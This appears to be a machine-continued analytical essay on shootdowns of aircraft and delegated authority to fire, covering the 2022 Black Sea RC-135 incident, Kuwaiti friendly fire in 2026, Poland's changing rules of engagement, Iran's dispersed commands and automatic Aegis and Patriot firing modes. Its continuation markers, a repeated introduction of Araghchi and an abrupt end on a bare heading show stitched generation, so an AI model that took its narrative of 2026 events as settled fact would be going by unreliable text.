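Regional commanders ordered the attack on the Korean airliner, a captain with standing authority fired on the Iranian one, and an operator with no authority to fire shot at the Ukrainian one. Moving the decision up or down a level would not obviously have prevented any of the three mistakes.

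### An ambiguous order over the Black Sea

On 29 September 2022, two Russian Su-27 fighters met a British RC-135, an unarmed surveillance plane with a crew of up to 30, in international airspace over the Black Sea. One of the Russian pilots fired two missiles at it.

For almost a year the public had only a milder version. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, told Parliament three weeks after the incident that a Russian jet had "released a missile in the vicinity of" the plane, according to 1News' *Russian fighter jet 'released' missile near UK spy plane* (2022). Wallace had suspended the flights and written to the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. Shoigu replied on 10 October that the Russian plane had suffered a "technical malfunction", the BBC's *Russian jet released missile near RAF aircraft over Black Sea* reported. Wallace told MPs that British analysis supported this explanation.

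In September 2023 three senior Western defence sources gave the BBC a different account, republished in RNZ's *Russian pilot fired at British spy plane, incident covered up as 'malfunction'* (2023). They said the RC-135, which intercepts communications, had picked up the Russians' radio traffic. A ground controller had told the pilots something like "you have the target". One pilot took this as permission to fire and launched a missile, which failed to lock on and missed. The other pilot did not think they had permission, and swore at him. The first pilot then released a second missile, which reportedly just fell from the wing.

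The accounts differ over how close the plane came to being destroyed. American officials had told The New York Times that the missile "did not launch properly", which is closer to a malfunction than a miss. The British defence ministry said much of the leaked American intelligence about the incident was untrue or manipulated, without saying which parts, and has not released the intercepts. But the American officials and the BBC's sources agree that the pilot misread an order from the ground. If so, he was not acting on standing authority, and no one had meant to order him to fire.

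Britain contained the incident by accepting an explanation it probably had reason to doubt. The ministry later said it had aimed to protect its operations and "avoid unnecessary escalation". Britain resumed the flights, escorted by Typhoon fighters carrying air-to-air missiles. The escorts may deter another shot, but if a Russian pilot misreads another order, armed British pilots will now be nearby, under their own rules of engagement.

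### Three American jets over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait. All six airmen ejected safely. US Central Command announced the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). It also thanked the Kuwaiti forces for their support.

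Jennings (2026), in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject*, noted that neither government had said which Kuwaiti unit fired. The Wall Street Journal then reported that it was a single F/A-18 fighter. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), the newspaper's sources said the pilot had launched three missiles soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, added that surface-to-air missiles were no longer the main explanation.

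Video that appeared that week supports this, if it is genuine. It seems to show an F/A-18 hitting an F-15E at close range, probably with a heat-seeking missile, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026). A former F/A-18 pilot told the site that he could imagine launching one missile by accident, but not three. He thought a ground controller might have persuaded the Kuwaiti pilot that the jets were hostile, but found even that barely plausible. Another pilot wondered whether the shots were deliberate, though no published evidence shows that they were.

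Three masked men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television in June that they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait below 50 feet (15 metres) to bomb an American camp. They said the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at their allies. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, noted that the report of a single F/A-18 was also still uncorroborated. Iranian television had an obvious interest in the story, but the story fits CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft. A pilot who has just heard that enemy jets are bombing his country is also more likely to mistake an F-15E for one of them than for a drone.

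Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in September that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, attributes the three losses to friendly fire but gives no cause. By contrast, two days after an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, CENTCOM announced a preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted it, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

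The rules Kuwait was using that morning are not public. If its air force had gone to "weapons free" during the raid, the pilot may not have needed permission to fire. Or a controller may have cleared each shot. The case therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how allies treat a mistake, but almost none about delegating the authority to fire.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Did the shooter have standing authority? | Correct identification? | Deaths | Political result |
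|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, Cuba, 1962 | No; two deputies acted without their commander's approval | Yes | 1 | Kennedy held back; the crisis ended by agreement |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | No; ground commanders ordered the shot | No | 269 | Condemnation and sanctions; new treaty article |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Yes; a superior also agreed | No | 290 | No open retaliation; compensation in 1996 |
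| Russian Su-24, 2015 | Disputed | Military aircraft, yes; nationality disputed | 2, both after the shot | Russian sanctions; seven-month break |
| US Global Hawk, 2019 | Unknown | Yes | 0 | Trump cancelled an air strike; cyberattack and sanctions |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | No; the operator broke procedure | No | 176 | Protests in Iran; international legal action |
| British RC-135, 2022 | No; the pilot misread an order | Apparently yes | 0 | Britain accepted "malfunction"; armed escorts |
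| Three US F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown | No | 0 | United States thanked Kuwait |

The shooters identified the target correctly in four of the eight cases and wrongly in the other four, and both groups led to disputes between governments. Better identification would have saved the 735 people on the three airliners, but it would not have prevented the shootdowns of the U-2 or the Global Hawk. After those two, the United States came closer to attacking in return than any affected government did after the other six.

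The number of deaths is a poor guide to how close a case came to fighting. The three deadliest shots led to no military retaliation, while the loss of an uncrewed drone nearly led to air strikes. This does not contradict Trump's statement that a crew would have made a big difference, because he was comparing two versions of the same event. The governments that suffered the losses in the table differ in almost everything else. Iran in 1988 was exhausted by eight years of war, Ukraine in 2020 had no realistic way to strike Iran, and South Korea would have had to attack a nuclear power.

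Existing relations between the governments explain more. One ally destroyed three fighters in a morning and was thanked the same day. The safe return of all six airmen helped, but allies have also forgiven fatal mistakes. *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* (Abraham, 2026) lists two from Iraq. In 1994, American fighters destroyed two US Army helicopters, killing 26 people, including British, French and Turkish officers. In 2003, American air defences shot down a British jet. Neither incident started a crisis between the governments. Allies are ready to believe that a shot was a mistake, whereas Iran insisted that the Vincennes had fired on purpose.

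Hostility doesn't make escalation certain, however. Britain was arming Ukraine against Russia in 2022 and still chose to call the firing of two missiles a malfunction. It could do so because nobody had died and there was no wreckage to explain.

After each shot, the injured government had at least hours, and usually days, to decide on a response. Kennedy's case is the most instructive because he had already agreed to retaliate, but the strike still needed his confirmation and he did not give it. If he had delegated that decision to the air force in advance, its pilots might have bombed a Soviet missile site while Khrushchev was deciding to withdraw.

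There was often time before the shot as well. Grechko and Garbuz had 80 minutes, and the Soviet commanders in 1983 had almost two hours. Flight 752 was the only case with too little time for a second telephone call, and the rule in that case was not to fire. These cases give little support to the argument that forces need standing authority because there is no time to ask, although none of them involved a real missile on its way to a ship.

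### What a list of famous cases leaves out

Only one row of the table shows an undisputed use of standing authority. In four others the shooter lacked it, and in three of those four the shooter also acted without a valid order. In the remaining three rows the facts are secret or in dispute. The shooters in the U-2, flight 752 and RC-135 cases exceeded the authority their governments had delegated, so these cases could support a complaint that governments controlled their forces too loosely as readily as a warning against delegation. Kennedy made a similar complaint on the day of the U-2 shootdown, when he said there was "always some SOB who doesn't get the word", referring to an American pilot who had strayed over Siberia in a different U-2.

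The bigger difficulty is that people remember these cases because something went badly wrong. By Malinovsky's count, American aircraft violated Cuban airspace eight times on 27 October 1962, but only one of those flights is well known. Few people write about a captain who had permission to fire, watched a contact turn away and did not shoot.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the share of crises in which the shooter had standing authority, and *b* the share of all tense encounters, quiet ones included, that take place under standing authority. The risk of a crisis per encounter under standing authority, divided by the risk under retained authority, is

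[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

Suppose half of all crises involve standing authority, so *s* is 0.5 and the first bracket equals 1. If 90 per cent of encounters take place under standing authority, the second bracket is 9, and standing authority is nine times safer than asking permission. If only 10 per cent do, it is nine times more dangerous. A list of crises can at best supply *s*. Nobody outside the armed forces knows *b*, and the armed forces may not know it either.

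Even shots that destroy an aircraft can be forgotten. The US National Security Agency counts more than 40 American reconnaissance aircraft shot down between 1945 and 1977, but most readers will have heard of only two, Anderson's U-2 and the one Francis Gary Powers was flying over the Soviet Union in 1960. Anyone judging by the famous cases alone would greatly overestimate how likely a shootdown has been to cause an international crisis.

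The list would also leave out any shootdown that led to a great war, because historians would treat it as a cause of that war and not as an incident that governments contained. The finding that leaders usually had time to stop therefore comes partly from how people choose the cases. On the same Saturday in 1962, the destroyer USS Cony dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The Council on Foreign Relations relates that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, that its officers had authority to use it if fired upon, and that one of the three refused to agree. If the other two had prevailed, that weekend might not be studied as an example of leaders' restraint. Historians still dispute what the submarine's orders allowed.

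Secrecy distorts the record further. Until the leak and the BBC's report, a researcher would have counted the RC-135 incident as an equipment failure. Other near misses are presumably still mislabeled in similar ways, and the ones that two governments have agreed to play down are the hardest to find.

Comparing two people who faced the same target under the same rules avoids some of these problems. While Rogers was preparing to fire on flight 655, Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides was following the same aircraft on radar. Carlson wrote the following year that he had judged it to be no threat. Over the Black Sea, two pilots in the same formation understood an instruction in opposite ways. In both cases the outcome depended on who was applying the rules. But we know about Carlson and the second Russian pilot only because someone near them fired.

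## Standing authority to fire in Iran and on NATO's eastern border, 2025–2026

Lists of famous shootdowns leave out the cases where someone had permission to fire and held back. A few such cases are now on record in Poland, because its government has been loosening its rules for firing in public and has had to explain why Russian missiles still got through. Iran went much further in 2026, when its foreign minister said in the middle of a war that isolated military units were acting on instructions they had received in advance.

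### Nineteen drones

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, 19 Russian drones entered Poland. Prime Minister Donald Tusk rejected suggestions that the incursion was a coincidence or that Ukraine was behind it. He said that "we decided to shoot down the drones that posed the greatest danger" (gov.pl, *Any Attack on Poland Will Be Met With Response*, 2025). His statement does not make clear whether ministers approved each shot or the armed forces applied an existing rule.

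A house in the village of Wyryki lost part of its roof that night. According to unofficial information cited in WP Tech's *Wykryć, rozpoznać, zniszczyć. Polska zmienia procedury, to odpowiedź dla Rosji* (2026), the missile that hit it came from a Polish F-16. In the threshold model, a state that fires over its own villages incurs a loss even when it has identified the target correctly, and that loss does not depend on the other government.

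Most long-range drones of the type Russia was using in 2025 are slow, so there was probably time for a telephone call about any one of them, but it is harder to make those calls about nineteen at once. Since then Russia has also used more jet-powered drones close to the Polish border, and several of its cruise missiles have come down in Poland.

### A Ukrainian fighter on the border

One of those missiles, a Kh-101, hit a field near Tarnawa-Kolonia in eastern Poland at 3:46 a.m. on 30 July 2026. Of the two Polish F-16s on duty, one was refuelling in the air and the other was near the Ukrainian border. At about 3:40, the pilot near the border and the command centre were following a second object, a Ukrainian MiG-29 that neither could identify. Some of Poland's ground-based air defences were tracking it too.

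Rzeczpospolita's *Gen. Ireneusz Nowak nie wyklucza, że 30 lipca mogło dojść do bratobójczego* (2026) says in its introduction that the F-16 pilot was one step from shooting down the MiG. In the interview itself, General Ireneusz Nowak, Poland's operational commander, said more cautiously that there had been a risk of friendly fire. If the Ukrainian pilot had lost concentration for 30 seconds and crossed the border, he said, the Poles might have had to decide whether to shoot.

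The Poles could not identify the MiG partly because Ukraine had not told them about it. Poland receives data from Virazh, a Ukrainian system that tracks Russian missiles and drones with a network of acoustic sensors, including smartphones on poles, and uses artificial intelligence to process what they pick up. Until that night, Ukraine shared data only on Russian objects. NV's *Poland says it nearly fired on Ukrainian MiG-29 during Russian missile incident* (2026) explains that Ukraine kept its own flights secret because Russia hunts its aircraft on the ground. A contact missing from the Ukrainian data could therefore have been a Ukrainian jet or a Russian missile that the sensors had failed to pick up. Nowak's command wrote to Kyiv afterwards, and Ukraine now reports its aircraft near the border, which reduced the danger of hitting one but did not change anyone's authority to fire.

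On 17 September Nowak ordered F-16 pilots in advance to shoot down a fast-moving object if it crossed into Poland. The object hit the ground near Yahodyn in Ukraine, 4 km short of the border, according to Großwald's *Poland Issues Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for Jet Drone at Border* (2026). A jet drone at, say, 500 km/h would have covered that distance in about half a minute.

This was standing authority on a very small scale. The general kept the decision but made it in advance for a single object, and left the pilots to establish whether the condition was met. Nowak's order was probably minutes old when the drone came down, so it had no time to go out of date, but an order like this requires a general who is awake and watching.

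### From sight to positive identification

Eleven days later Cezary Tomczyk, a deputy defence minister, announced a more general change. Poland's peacetime procedure had required "visual identification", meaning that a fighter had to fly close enough for its pilot to see what the object was. From 1 October the requirement became "positive identification", which allowed the pilot or the operational commander to decide to fire based on other data.

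Tomczyk's statements give a fairly full list of the evidence that may replace visual identification. Notes From Poland's *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (2026) mentions speed, altitude, trajectory and other flight parameters from radar and other sensors, along with the lack of a friendly reply to an electronic query. InternetUA's *Польща змінює правила дій військової авіації щодо ворожих повітряних цілей* (2026) adds entry into a zone closed to flights and information from Ukraine. A pilot needs several of these signs together, enough to give what Tomczyk called a "sufficiently high degree of certainty". He did not give a numerical threshold, and publishing one would show Russia how to stay below it.

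Requiring several signs works well if they are independent. Suppose that one unknown contact in ten near the border is a real threat, and that each sign is four times as likely to come from a threat as from something harmless. The odds that a contact is a threat start at 1 to 9. One sign raises them to 4 to 9, a second to 16 to 9, and a third to 64 to 9. These numbers are invented, as are those in the last column, which are based on the assumption that a flight ban has cleared away most harmless traffic, so that one contact in four is a threat.

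| Signs present | Chance of a threat, ordinary traffic | Chance of a threat, after a flight ban |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31% | 57% |
| Two | 64% | 84% |
| Three | 88% | 96% |

A government that wants to be 80 per cent sure before firing needs three signs in ordinary traffic but only two after a flight ban. This may be the best argument for the closed zone that Poland is preparing, which is to extend a few tens of kilometres inland from its eastern border. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Polonya*, Tomczyk hopes to have the zone in force at the end of December or early in 2027 and says it will give pilots another basis for firing.

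But several signs may have one cause. A Ukrainian fighter chasing a cruise missile towards Poland flies fast, follows much the same path as the missile, and may not answer a Polish electronic query. If it strays over the border, it also enters the closed zone. All four signs arise because it is chasing the missile, yet the table would wrongly put the chance of a threat above 95 per cent, even with ordinary traffic. An airliner that has lost electrical power and drifted off its route could produce similar signs, though it would fly higher and probably slower.

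Tomczyk acknowledged that the change was something of a novelty in NATO and that states normally reserve the method for war or an emergency. He justified it by saying that fast jet drones and cruise missiles leave very little time to react. The old procedure also puts pilots in some danger of flying into the ground, because they may have to look at a cruise missile at night, in cloud and at low altitude.

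### Does the rule cover crewed aircraft?

Großwald's *Signal No. 155 · Poland to allow shoot-downs without seeing the target* (2026) pointed out at the time that Tomczyk's announcement did not say whether the rule covered crewed aircraft. His words suggest that it does, because he spoke of foreign aircraft in general and said that the visual procedure he was replacing applied to drones, planes and helicopters. A Russian helicopter was among the previous year's intruders. But every example he gave of why Poland needed the change was a drone or a missile.

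For a missile over Polish territory, the crisis cost *K* is close to zero, because Russia can hardly object to Poland destroying a weapon that is falling on it. For a helicopter with a crew, *K* could be very high, as Turkey found after shooting down the Su-24. Radar and flight path are also better evidence that an object is fast and unfriendly than of whether anyone is aboard. A rule that treats missiles and helicopters alike is therefore least reliable on whether the target has a crew, which is the fact that matters most to the government. The drafters could have kept crewed aircraft under the visual procedure or reserved the decision on them to the operational commander, and the classified text may do one of these.

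### A Swedish pilot under a NATO headquarters

The first well-documented test of the new procedure was on 20 November 2026, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. Polish authorities assessed 11 approaching objects as potential threats, and three crossed the border. Two Polish F-16s, two Swedish Gripens, a Polish early-warning aircraft and a Dutch tanker were in the air.

One Gripen pilot tried to intercept an object provisionally classed as a Kh-101. Meier (2026), in *Swedish Gripen cleared to shoot down Russian missile over Poland*, relays Nowak's account that the Swedes were flying under NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany, which had issued a conditional authorisation letting pilots decide whether to fire once they had met the requirements for identification and engagement. In bad weather, the pilot could not confirm the target by eye or with the jet's electro-optical sensors,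 and did not fire. All three objects came down in south-eastern Poland, hurting nobody and doing no serious damage.

A Swedish pilot was to apply a NATO permission over Poland, under procedures that Polish officers say also cover allied aircraft. Poland, NATO and Sweden can each add conditions. Poland decides what may happen in its airspace, NATO's centre controls the allied fighters, and Sweden can presumably set tighter limits for its own pilots. The Swedish armed forces confirmed the mission and the poor visibility but did not mention the authorisation.

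It is a little puzzling that the pilot held fire, because the October change was meant to remove the need for anyone to see the target. Perhaps Uedem's conditions were stricter than Poland's and still required some kind of image. Or perhaps the radar data did not provide enough certainty in an area where a Ukrainian fighter had caused confusion in July. The wreckage gives the second explanation some support, since officials at first thought that one of the three wrecks was a jet-powered drone and later said that all three were cruise missiles. If investigators could misidentify an object lying in a field, a pilot could reasonably be unsure about one in cloud.

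Nowak had already told Rzeczpospolita in September that the command system needed correcting (*Gen. Nowak*, 2026). *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (Altman, 2026) reported on 15 September that the senior American air force officer in Europe was putting a new NATO air-defence plan into effect in response to Russian drones and missiles entering allied territory. After the November missiles, NATO also decided to send Poland an AWACS, a large, unarmed radar aircraft that can follow low-flying missiles from above when hills hide them from ground radars. Positive identification depends on this kind of data.

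On 25 November the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, told a radio station that Polish pilots had the authority to shoot down objects entering the country's airspace. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he said that such orders had been given several times, and that pilots could use their weapons if they had the means and the permission. He seems to have been describing a series of delegations rather than a permanent one, each issued for a particular night, with the pilot judging whether the target meets the conditions. The order of 17 September and Uedem's authorisation of 20 November both fit this pattern.

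### Calls for fewer restrictions

On 29 November, Bartosz Grodecki, head of the National Security Bureau, which advises Poland's president, called for removing legal and procedural limits that stop Poland and its allies from intercepting Russian missiles and drones. If pilots are in doubt, he said, the law should let them destroy an object without visual confirmation, according to h.ua's *Польща запропонувала зміни для збиття російських ракет і дронів* (2026). The October procedures had needed no new legislation, according to h.ua's *Польща спростила збиття повітряних об'єктів з 1 жовтня* (2026). Grodecki evidently thought those procedures had not gone far enough, or that pilots would remain cautious until parliament protected them.

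He also argued that if NATO does not react to drones and missiles in its airspace, Moscow will take this as weakness. The strength of this deterrence argument depends on whether Russia is sending them on purpose. Nowak said he was 80 per cent convinced that the Kh-101 of 30 July had been programmed to hit the Polish border area, since its route led to no other target in Ukraine. If he is right, someone in Russia chose that route and might choose differently after a few interceptions. If a missile strays because its guidance has failed, there is still a good case for shooting it down before it hurts someone, but doing so won't deter similar failures.

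Grodecki's words "in doubt" are difficult because a pilot who is in doubt about a target has not reached a high degree of certainty. The weather that stopped the Gripen pilot on 20 November would have hidden a Ukrainian MiG just as well as a missile, and the friendly-fire losses over Kuwait in March showed that a pilot who expects a raid can mistake an ally's jets for the enemy's. Grodecki may have meant only that a pilot with a good radar identification should not have to wait for a visual one as well. If so, he was asking for what the October procedures were supposed to provide.

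The more contentious proposal is to intercept missiles over Ukraine before they reach Poland. Grodecki said this would give a better chance of destroying them, and the extra time to engage supports his claim. A cruise missile flying at 720 km/h covers 12 km a minute, so a fighter allowed to engage it 50 km before the border gains about four minutes. Debris would also land further from Polish villages, but it could still hit Ukrainian ones.

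Grodecki accepted that the decision belonged to NATO, and Kosiniak-Kamysz had said four days earlier that he saw too little readiness for it among the allies. He stressed that Poland was not at war with Russia and that no NATO member had declared itself to be. The objection is partly legal and partly about the consequences. According to a 26 November headline on h.ua, Dan, presumably Romania's president Nicușor Dan, took the view that intercepting Russian targets over Ukraine would mean taking part in the war.

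A fighter over western Ukraine would also be within reach of Russian weapons, and if an allied pilot were killed there, governments would face a quite different kind of decision. Identification would be harder too, because most of the fast aircraft in that airspace would be Ukrainian. Pilots would have to spend some of the four extra minutes making sure their target was not one of them.

### Iran's mosaic defence

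Poland has delegated the authority to fire so that it can react quickly. Iran began delegating it for fear that an enemy would kill its leaders or cut them off at the start of a war. The Guards had watched American forces overthrow Saddam Hussein's highly centralised government in three weeks in 2003. From 2008 they reorganised into provincial commands, roughly one for each of Iran's 31 provinces, each with its own troops and volunteer militia. This "mosaic defence" is meant to let each province keep fighting by itself if it loses contact with Tehran.

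Such a command cannot ask for permission, so its superiors must tell it beforehand what to do. Hajizadeh had described something similar for air defence in 2016. The fear behind the system proved justified. Israeli strikes in June 2025 killed Hajizadeh, Salami and Rashid, three of the commanders who had celebrated the downing of the Global Hawk. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei. Iran fired back both times.

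In March 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that military units were isolated and acting on general instructions issued in advance. Serving ministers rarely say this during a war. Governments generally insist that they control their forces, partly because an enemy who doubts it has less reason to negotiate.

### Who ordered the strikes on Oman?

Early in March, Iranian drones struck the Omani port of Duqm. Oman had carried messages between Tehran and Washington for years, and Iran had less reason to attack it than almost any other neighbour. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that what happened in Oman had not been the government's choice.

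Oman was struck, and Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, blamed units following earlier instructions, but it is not known who selected the target. A unit may have applied its instructions correctly. The United States has had an agreement to use Duqm since 2019, so if the instructions listed ports available to the US Navy, they would have included Duqm unless someone had thought to make an exception for a mediator. That would be a mistake of valuation built into the rule before the war started. Alternatively, a local commander may have stretched the instructions, or the drones may have gone astray. It is also possible that someone senior ordered the attack and Araghchi disowned it to save the relationship with Oman.

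His statement does not help much in choosing between these, because he had good reason to make it whether or not it was true, much as Turkish officials had reason in 2016 to say that a pilot had acted alone. A foreign minister may also not know what the Guards have ordered.

"Mosaic defence" may be the wrong explanation for Duqm. The provincial commands exist mainly to wage a guerrilla war against an invading army. The Guards' long-range missiles and many of their drones belong to the aerospace force, which has its own chain of command. Its launch units may well have had separate instructions for a war in which orders stopped coming from Tehran, and Araghchi's description would also fit those. But it would be speculation to say that a provincial commander attacked Oman because the doctrine allowed it.

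### Being able to stop

A dispersed force whose commands can act independently is hard to destroy, but it is also hard to call off. If there are 31 commands and an attack has an even chance of silencing each one, the chance that it silences all of them is 1 in 2 to the power of 31, or about one in two billion. If Tehran then agrees to a ceasefire, and each command has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the order and obeying it on the first day, the chance that all 31 stop that day is 0.95 to the power of 31, or about 20 per cent. At 99 per cent for each command, the chance rises to 73 per cent, which still leaves more than one chance in four that at least one command keeps firing.

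The calculation assumes that the commands are independent, but they are not. A telephone outage would keep the order from many provinces at once, while a radio broadcast from Tehran might reach nearly all of them. Even so, one launch is enough for the other side to conclude that Iran has broken the ceasefire.

The end of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 came close to this. On 24 June, after the ceasefire was due to begin, Israel said it had detected missiles from Iran, and Iran denied firing any. A unit may not have heard about the ceasefire in time, someone may have deliberately fired a final salvo, or Iran's denial may have been true. Trump pressed Israel to hold back, Israel limited its reply to a radar site, and the ceasefire held.

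The hard part is getting the order to stop to a command that has lost contact, and Iran has little reason to publish how it would do this. Each of the obvious remedies gives up some of the benefit of dispersal. Instructions could lapse after three days unless Tehran renews them, but then an enemy could stop the provinces from firing by keeping Tehran silent for that long. Commanders could be told to stop when state radio announces a ceasefire, but an enemy who captures or imitates the station could announce one. Narrowing the instructions themselves would give up less. A list of countries that no isolated unit may attack would have protected Oman, if the strike really did come from such a unit, and would hardly have reduced Iran's ability to survive.

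### A narrow rule and a broad one

The Polish permission covers objects that have entered, or are about to enter, one country's airspace. Those who issued it can change it overnight, and an operations centre is usually in contact with the pilot. Araghchi described general instructions to unsupervised units in a war with targets in several countries. Both count as standing authority because someone gave permission in advance, but they have little else in common.

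The two arrangements also fail in different ways. On 20 November three cruise missiles landed under the Polish arrangement because a pilot could not be sure of one of them. If one had hit a block of flats, it could have been a disaster, and demands for looser rules would have been hard to resist. If Araghchi was right, Iran's arrangement led its forces to attack a country that was trying to help it. A government can see the first kind of failure in the wreckage the next morning and adjust the rule, as Poland has been doing since July. With the second kind, the people who wrote the instructions may be dead, and the unit following them may be out of reach.

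Supervision, though, depends on radios, headquarters and early-warning aircraft that Russia would attack at the start of a war. Nothing that happened over Poland in 2025 or 2026 tested what allied pilots would do without them. If NATO forces lost contact with the headquarters at Uedem, the alliance would face the choice Iran's planners made in 2008, whether forces should wait for orders or have them in advance.

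## Air defences that fire on pre-set rules

The US Navy has dealt with a smaller version of that choice since 1983, when it fielded the Aegis combat system. Aegis connects a warship's radar to its weapons, and its central computer can launch missiles by itself under conditions the captain approved beforehand. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system, can also fire automatically. Crews of each system have shot down friendly aircraft. Because the shooters and the victims were on the same side, investigators could question both and examine the equipment, which is rarely possible after a shootdown between hostile states.

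### Doctrine statements

Aegis crews enter their conditions as "doctrine statements", each of which pairs a description of a radar track with an action. *Army of None* (2018), Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, for which he watched Aegis sailors train, explains how crews write these statements. Months before a deployment, the ship's officers and senior sailors study the region and the weapons they may meet there, draft the statements and submit them to the captain. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different statements from one bound for the western Pacific. Only the captain may activate a statement, unless a written order has passed that power to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons during a watch.

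The crew can choose how much of the work to leave to the computer. In manual operation, sailors prepare and fire every shot. Under "Semi-Auto" doctrine the computer does part of the preparation, and under "Auto SM" it does more, but a person must still fire. Under "Auto-Special" the computer fires at any track that meets the pre-set conditions unless somebody stops it. A captain can use Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles at the same time.

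Auto-Special is therefore a standing authority to fire that the captain gives to a computer. The crew can withdraw it at once by turning a key, which cuts the electrical circuit needed for any launch. In the drills Scharre watched, the tactical action officer turned the key to green just before each shot and back to red right after it, even with Auto-Special active. The crew could also destroy a missile after launch.

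### One rule and three contacts

The Navy keeps its real statements secret, so the following rule and its numbers are invented:

*If a contact is within 30 km, heading for the ship, below 500 metres, faster than 120 metres a second and gives no valid transponder reply, fire. If it is heading for the ship and gives no valid reply but fails another test, alert the crew.*

| | Cruise missile | Airliner with a faulty transponder | Friendly jet returning to a carrier beside the ship |
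|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 27 km | 25 km | 20 km |
| Heading | Towards the ship | Towards the ship | Towards the ship |
| Height | 10 m | 3,000 m, climbing | 400 m, descending |
| Speed | 270 m/s | 180 m/s | 130 m/s |
| Valid reply | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Fire | Alert the crew | No action |

The airliner is safe only because of its height. If the captain raised the ceiling to 5,000 metres to catch missiles that dive from above, the airliner would meet every condition for firing. The friendly jet is safe only because of its transponder. If that fails, or if the ship's equipment cannot read the reply, the rule treats the jet as a missile, because it counts the lack of a reply as hostile, much as "weapons free" does. Raising the speed threshold to 200 metres a second would protect the jet but let a slower missile through.

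Crews can find some of these problems in advance. When an Aegis ship arrives in a new area, the sailors activate their statements with the key at red and see what the computer would have fired at. This test will reveal a rule that the daily flight to Dubai would trigger, but it is less likely to reveal a transponder fault that begins two weeks later.

### A Tornado and an F-16

Patriot crews had much less control over their rules in 2003. They could choose among a few modes, but designers and testers had written the conditions behind those modes years earlier.

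On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 5,500 metres, killing both airmen. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their computer showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the descending jet met the computer's criteria for such missiles, which were very broad because they covered the many kinds available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

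A transponder reply would have prevented the classification, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault. The board of inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery did not have it loaded.

The battery was also short of information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. A 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision. She asked the other batteries whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might have been in the wrong place, so she learned little from their answers.

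*Army of None* says the crew had seconds to decide, while the Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute. The difference matters because the board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the Tornado had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

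The next day, another Patriot battery's radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which disabled the radar but hurt nobody. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes the shot as a response to the tracking.

### The F/A-18

The Army then ordered Patriot crews to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby. To fire at such a target, a crew now had to bring the launchers to "operate" and approve the shot. The batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which nobody expected a computer to confuse with aircraft.

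On 2 April a battery on the road to Baghdad detected what looked like a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None*, nothing was there. The Army had strung its batteries out along the road instead of spreading them over an area, and interference between two of their radars had probably produced a false track. The battery's commander ordered the launchers to operate, and two missiles launched immediately. They flew to where the target should have been, searched for it and found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the missiles and tried to evade them, but they killed him. His transponder was working, and the Patriot's radar correctly showed his jet as an aircraft.

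Other accounts put more of the blame on people. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the official investigation found that two batteries had misidentified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, found that the computer recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

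These accounts disagree about the last human act before the launch, and the published summary of the investigation was too brief to settle it. If Scharre is right, the new safeguard failed because the system was in automatic mode. Moving the launchers out of standby looked like a precaution that left time for a decision, but it allowed the system to fire without any further human action.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

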